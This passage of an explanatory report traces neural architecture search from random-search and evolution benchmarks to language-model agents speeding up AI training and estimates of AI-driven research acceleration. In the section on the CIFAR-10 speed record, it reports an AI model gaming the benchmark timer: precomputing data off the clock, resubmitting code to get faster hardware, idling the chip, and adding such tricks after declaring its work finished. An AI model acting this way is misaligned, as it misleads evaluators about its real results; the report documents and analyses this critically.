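Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, examined how much such methods gain over random search. They found that earlier papers had made random search look weak by trying very few random architectures. The ENAS paper had compared its method with only one. The paper on DARTS, which blends the possible operations and adjusts the mixture by gradient descent, had used 24.

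Li and Talwalkar drew more than 700 random architectures and stopped training the weak ones early. Every network trained for one pass over the images. The best quarter then continued for four times as long, and this repeated up to a limit of 300 passes. In a second method, they combined random search with shared weights like those in ENAS. All the results below come from comparable search spaces built from cells:

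| Method | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 24 architectures | 96.71% | Published average |
| Random search with early stopping | 96.97% (best 97.15%) | Average of ten trainings of one architecture |
| ENAS | 97.11% | Published best result |
| Random search with shared weights | 97.15% | Average of ten trainings of one architecture |
| DARTS | 97.24% | Published average |

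Random search with early stopping matched ENAS only in its best training run, and its average accuracy was slightly lower. Random search with shared weights performed better, although its average fell to 97.08% when the whole search was repeated five times. DARTS was more accurate than both, but all the methods were within about half a percentage point of each other. Even the best of 24 random architectures was two points more accurate than the network that evolution found in 2017. Newer training techniques account for part of that gap, but much of it probably comes from the human-designed search space.

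Li and Talwalkar's results do not contradict the AmoebaNet comparison, because the two studies used random search differently. Real and colleagues gave every random network the same training and showed that evolution makes better use of 20,000 networks than random search does. Li and Talwalkar objected that random search is far more efficient if it abandons weak candidates early. They did not run evolution themselves, so their results do not show which method would perform better on equal terms.

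They also found that short training can misrank networks, which is a problem for any search that relies on it. When they trained four architectures from DARTS, the one that led after 100 passes was the worst after 600. The 2017 search evaluated networks after only 28 additional passes, so it may have discarded some that would have done well with longer training.

### Where the question stands in 2026

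How well random search does depends on how common good networks are in the search space. *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) notes that the best of k random networks will on average be in the top 100/k percent of the space. With 700 networks, that is the top 0.14%. If one network in a hundred is nearly as good as the best, 700 draws are plenty and a more sophisticated algorithm can gain little. If only one in a million is any good, 700 draws will almost certainly miss them all, and a method that can build on partial successes has an advantage.

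Recent results are mixed. The survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) states that random search often matches or beats more structured methods on a fixed budget. However, its argument is mainly about grid search, which wastes trials on settings that hardly matter, and has little bearing on evolution. *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025) found that, on images of diseased tissue, evolution consistently beat random search when it began with a specially chosen population.

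The most direct recent comparison is in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), which tested the 2018 evolutionary algorithm and random search in the same search spaces, set up by a language model. Each method won on three of six tasks, but evolution won by wider margins. When networks had to count the different classes in a grid of four CIFAR-10 images, evolution had an error of 8.5% and random search 11.3%. On the classification tasks that random search won, it led by less than one point. The evolution results come from single runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

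Jeong and colleagues also list earlier results from einspace, a much more open search space that assembles networks from basic operations according to a grammar. Researchers still search it with the 2018 algorithm, as in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026), and can begin with architectures already known to work. Averaging the listed errors over seven classification tasks gives:

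| Search space | Method | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS cells | Random search | 17.6% |
| einspace | Random search | 39.8% |
| einspace | Evolution from scratch | 35.3% |
| einspace | Evolution from human-designed networks | 20.3% |

The searches had different budgets, and an average over such varied tasks is crude, but the differences are large. For random search, the narrower space cut the error by 22 points. Within einspace, switching from random search to evolution cut it by less than 5 points. All of that improvement came from two tasks, and random search did better on three others. Starting evolution from human-designed networks cut the error by another 15 points with half as many candidates. The 2017 experiment most resembles evolution from scratch in einspace, though Real and colleagues had far more computation to make up for the difficult start.

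## From evolved classifiers to AI systems that improve AI training

In May 2017, a month before the final version of the evolution paper, Le and Zoph presented Google Brain's work on automated design to a wider audience in a blog post. They called the approach AutoML, for automated machine learning. The post cites the evolution paper but explains only the reinforcement-learning controller. Le and Zoph hoped that such methods would inspire new types of networks and let non-experts build networks for their own needs. Their example of a new type was a network, designed by the controller, that predicts the next word in a text. It multiplies two values at a point where human designs rarely do, and researchers had recently proposed a simpler form of the same idea.

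Le and Zoph presented AutoML as a way to save engineers' time, not as AI that improves itself. But over the next three years, Google's researchers extended the search from image classifiers to language, and then to the learning procedure.

### Searching for more than image classifiers

*Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (So, 2019) describes an evolutionary search for a better version of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The search judged candidates by their performance on English–German translation. Training a translation network takes far more computation than training a CIFAR-10 classifier, so the researchers filled the first population with copies of the Transformer instead of poor networks, and they stopped training weak candidates early to leave more computation for promising ones. The 2017 search had trained every child network for the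 same 25,600 steps.

The resulting Evolved Transformer has pairs of side-by-side convolutions near the input of both the half that processes the source sentence and the half that generates the translation. It translated better than the original Transformer at every size tested. The gain was largest in small networks of about 7 million parameters, and a bigger version beat the largest Transformer while using 37.6% fewer parameters. The search started from a strong human design, so it deserves less credit for the layout than the 2017 search does for its own.

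In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) instead removed as many human-made parts as they could. Their search produces whole learning algorithms, written as short programs with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an input into a guess, and Learn uses the right answer to adjust the memory. The programs can use 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level on numbers, vectors and matrices. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to compute the gradient from simpler operations.

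Even a linear model, much simpler than a neural network, needs several of these steps. Predict has to multiply the input x by the weights w and sum the results, which gives the guess p = w · x. If y is the right answer and η a small learning rate, Learn has to carry out the update

w ← w + η(y − p)x

This takes a subtraction, two multiplications and an addition, each of which must read from and write to the right memory addresses. One wrong address can stop the program from learning anything. Good programs can therefore be as rare as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task, and random search made too little progress.

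Evolution started from empty programs and followed the same cycle as the AmoebaNet search. A mutation inserted or deleted an instruction, rewrote a whole function at random, or changed one detail of an instruction. The tasks were small enough for a single processor core to test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. One example was telling two CIFAR-10 classes apart after compressing each image to between 8 and 256 numbers.

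On artificial tasks whose right answers came from other neural networks, evolution rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients layer by layer. On the CIFAR-10 tasks, evolved programs beat a hand-designed network of this kind. The best programs used known techniques, such as averaging the weights over the course of training.

Distinguishing two classes is much easier than the ten-class problem of 2017, so the accuracies are not comparable. AutoML-Zero matters because its search found a learning method, whereas the 2017 search started with one. People still supplied the three functions, their order and the tasks.

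### When a language model proposes the changes

In all these searches, the program chose mutations at random and relied on selection to discard the failures. A large language model, trained on huge amounts of text and code, can read a program and suggest a change that has some reason to work. The rest of the loop stays the same. A computer tests the proposal and, if it scores well, keeps it as a basis for later proposals.

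Alhussein Fawzi, who led early work of this kind at Google DeepMind, explained in Mindstone's talk *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive* that the loop is still necessary because a language model asked directly for a faster algorithm tends to return one that doesn't work or is already known. His team's 2023 system, FunSearch, therefore prompted a language model for many candidates, automatically discarded the incorrect ones and evolved the rest.

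AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor, uses several language models and can work on entire code bases. Kahn (2025), in *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company*, reports that AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication in Google's Gemini models 23% faster and another key step in Transformers 32% faster. Each figure applies to one operation, so the overall speedup must have been smaller. The 2017 search could not have made either improvement, because its mutations could rearrange convolutions but not rewrite the code that carries them out.

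Informed proposals also reduce the number of trials. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent spend two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes. AutoML-Zero tested that many programs in less than a second on one processor core, though its programs were far smaller. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster, so their benefit was not limited to the small model.

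These proposals are informed largely by other people's work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Over two weeks and about 10,000 training runs, the better agent reached 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. It relied heavily on methods that human contestants had published, and Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times across both agents. In one phase, the staff required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

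### Training to 94% on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 allows a more direct comparison with 2017, because people still compete to train a network on it to 94% accuracy as fast as possible, and an average evolution run reached almost exactly that accuracy. Competitors usually use one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The measured time includes making predictions on the test images, and a recipe counts only if it averages at least 94% over repeated trainings. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a hand-made recipe that needs 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and uses a network with only seven convolutions and 2 million parameters.

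Jordan took most of the architecture from an earlier record. The speed came mainly from changes to how the network starts out and trains:

| Change, added to those above it | Passes over the images | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 45 | 18.3 |
| Set the first layer in advance from statistics of small image patches | 21 | 8.0 |
| Start the other convolutions so that they partly copy their input | 18 | 6.8 |
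| Raise the learning rate of some parameters 64-fold | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Use Lookahead, a method that steadies the weight updates | 12 | 4.6 |
| Classify six versions of each test image and combine the results | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Mirror each training image on alternate passes instead of at random | 9.9 | 3.83 |
| Compile the code for the processor | 9.9 | 3.29 |

Most of these changes are simple, but none of the 2017 mutations could have made them, because people had fixed most of the training recipe in advance. A search over architectures alone would have missed most of this speed-up.

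The record has since fallen three times:

| Solution | Time | FLOPs | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2024 | 3.29 s | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | Made by hand, building on earlier records |
| Jordan, later version | 2.59 s | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | Made by hand |
| Hiverge | 1.98 s | – | From a company that builds AI for designing algorithms |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 1.828 s | – | An AI model's changes to Hiverge's solution |

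The second row comes from Jordan's code repository, *cifar10-airbench*. Hiverge, which Fawzi co-founded, has a system called the Hive that combines a language model with an evolutionary search. According to insideHPC's *Google DeepMind Alumni Launch 'Algorithm Factory' with $5M Seed Funding* (2025), which reproduces the company's announcement, the Hive found training algorithms more than 15% better than human-engineered ones on "well-established AI benchmarks". The announcement does not name CIFAR-10 or describe how the company's engineers and its AI divided the work. The 1.98-second record is weak evidence of what AI can do alone, both because that division is unknown and because the record keeps human inventions such as the preset first layer.

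An average evolution run in 2017 used 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 250,000 times as many as Jordan's 2024 recipe. The larger figure covers an entire search with thousands of trainings, while the smaller one covers a single training with a finished recipe and leaves out every experiment that led to it. Comparing one training with another is fairer. By the estimate given earlier, training Wide ResNet 28-10 to 96.0% accuracy takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Jordan's 2024 recipe for 96% uses 7.2 × 10¹⁵, about 40 times fewer, though part of its accuracy comes from classifying several versions of each test image.

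### An AI model takes the record

In July 2026 Fulcrum, a group developing a benchmark for AI research skills, tested whether AI models could beat the 1.98-second record on their own. It gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five runs each. The models had no internet access, but they could write and execute code and use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per run.

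Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on Hiverge's solution, so Fulcrum let them start from Jordan's 2.59-second recipe. They then achieved measured gains of about 23%, mostly by shortening the training. These figures overstate the improvement, because Fulcrum had first lengthened the recipe's training to make sure it reached 94% accuracy.

Fable found a real improvement by training first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on 28 by 28, and on the full 32 by 32 only towards the end. The network needs slightly more passes because small images contain less detail, but each early pass takes much less compute. Researchers had long used this technique on ImageNet, though it was missing from the published CIFAR-10 records. Four of Fable's five runs used some form of it. The other two models considered it but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that the existing recipe already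 included it.

Fable had beaten Hiverge's solution by 22.0% on the test's own timer. Fulcrum then examined the code, removed the changes that only exploited how the test measured time, and timed 200 runs of the best solution. The remaining gain was 7.6%, or 0.15 seconds.

Fable had used several tricks. It prepared the randomly altered training images before the clock started, and it repeatedly submitted equivalent copies of its code to try to get a faster machine. It also left the processor idle for 60 untimed seconds, because a cool chip runs slightly faster. In its notes, Fable reserved the word "genuine" for other speed-ups. It added several of the tricks after it had reported that its work was finished and an automatic message had told it to keep going.

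The 2017 experiment was much better protected against this kind of failure. No mutation could change the code that measured fitness, so selection could exploit little more than chance features of the validation images, and the separate test set guarded against that. A hidden test set would not have exposed Fable's tricks, because they affected the timing and not the accuracy, so Fulcrum needed people to read the code. The speed contest also has no separate images for a final check, because Jordan's rules set the 94% target on the test images. Anyone who refines a recipe under these rules is selecting on those images, and a recipe that averages 94.01% on them might fall just short of the target on new ones.

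The 2017 experiment also used small mutations so that the researchers would not build a known answer into the search. Language models may already contain the answer. When Fulcrum tried weaker starting points, it found that Fable had memorised Hiverge's entire solution and that the other two models had memorised Jordan's. Starting each model from the best recipe it could improve reduces this problem, because remembering that recipe no longer helps. It still does not show whether a model invented an idea or remembered it from elsewhere, and Fable probably remembered the idea of using smaller images.

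### Was the 2017 search an early case of self-improvement?

The 2017 search automated AI design, and in that sense it belongs to the history of AI systems that improve AI. But it did not improve itself, which would have required its output to make the next round of design better. The evolved network classified images and could not help design networks. The search algorithm also stayed the same, with workers following one routine and using the same eleven mutations for all 256 hours. The feature closest to an exception was a variant in which children inherited their mutation probabilities from a parent, but it did not improve the results.

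Each improvement did make the next one easier to reach, because later individuals descended from better parents. But an engineer who improves a bridge in stages also builds on earlier improvements, without necessarily becoming a better engineer.

Language models make a closed loop possible because they can both propose improvements and benefit from them. AlphaEvolve closed part of this loop by speeding up operations in the language models that such systems depend on. Fable's record did not, because its recipe trains an image classifier rather than a language model. The practical question is how much AI now contributes to the whole process of building better AI, including choosing what to try and running the experiments.

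In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

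This shows that progress on one measure accelerated, but not that AI caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on AI doing research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that was already available. Gw presents this as the default explanation rather than an established fact. The measure, pretraining loss, is also narrow. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

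Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the contributions simply add up, progress without that assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

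The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

Anthropic's speedup also has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were too weak to explain that jump, and Anthropic's may be the same improvement a year later. METR's account partly allows for this, since it gives other factors a larger role in late 2025 and AI a larger one by October 2026. In 2017, Real and colleagues could test the effect of selection by switching it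 off, but nobody can rerun a year at Anthropic without AI assistance, so estimates of its effect depend much more on judgement.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation of research as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity and had not worked on the assessment. The definition requires only a plausible cause, so Anthropic could meet the threshold even while researchers disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.
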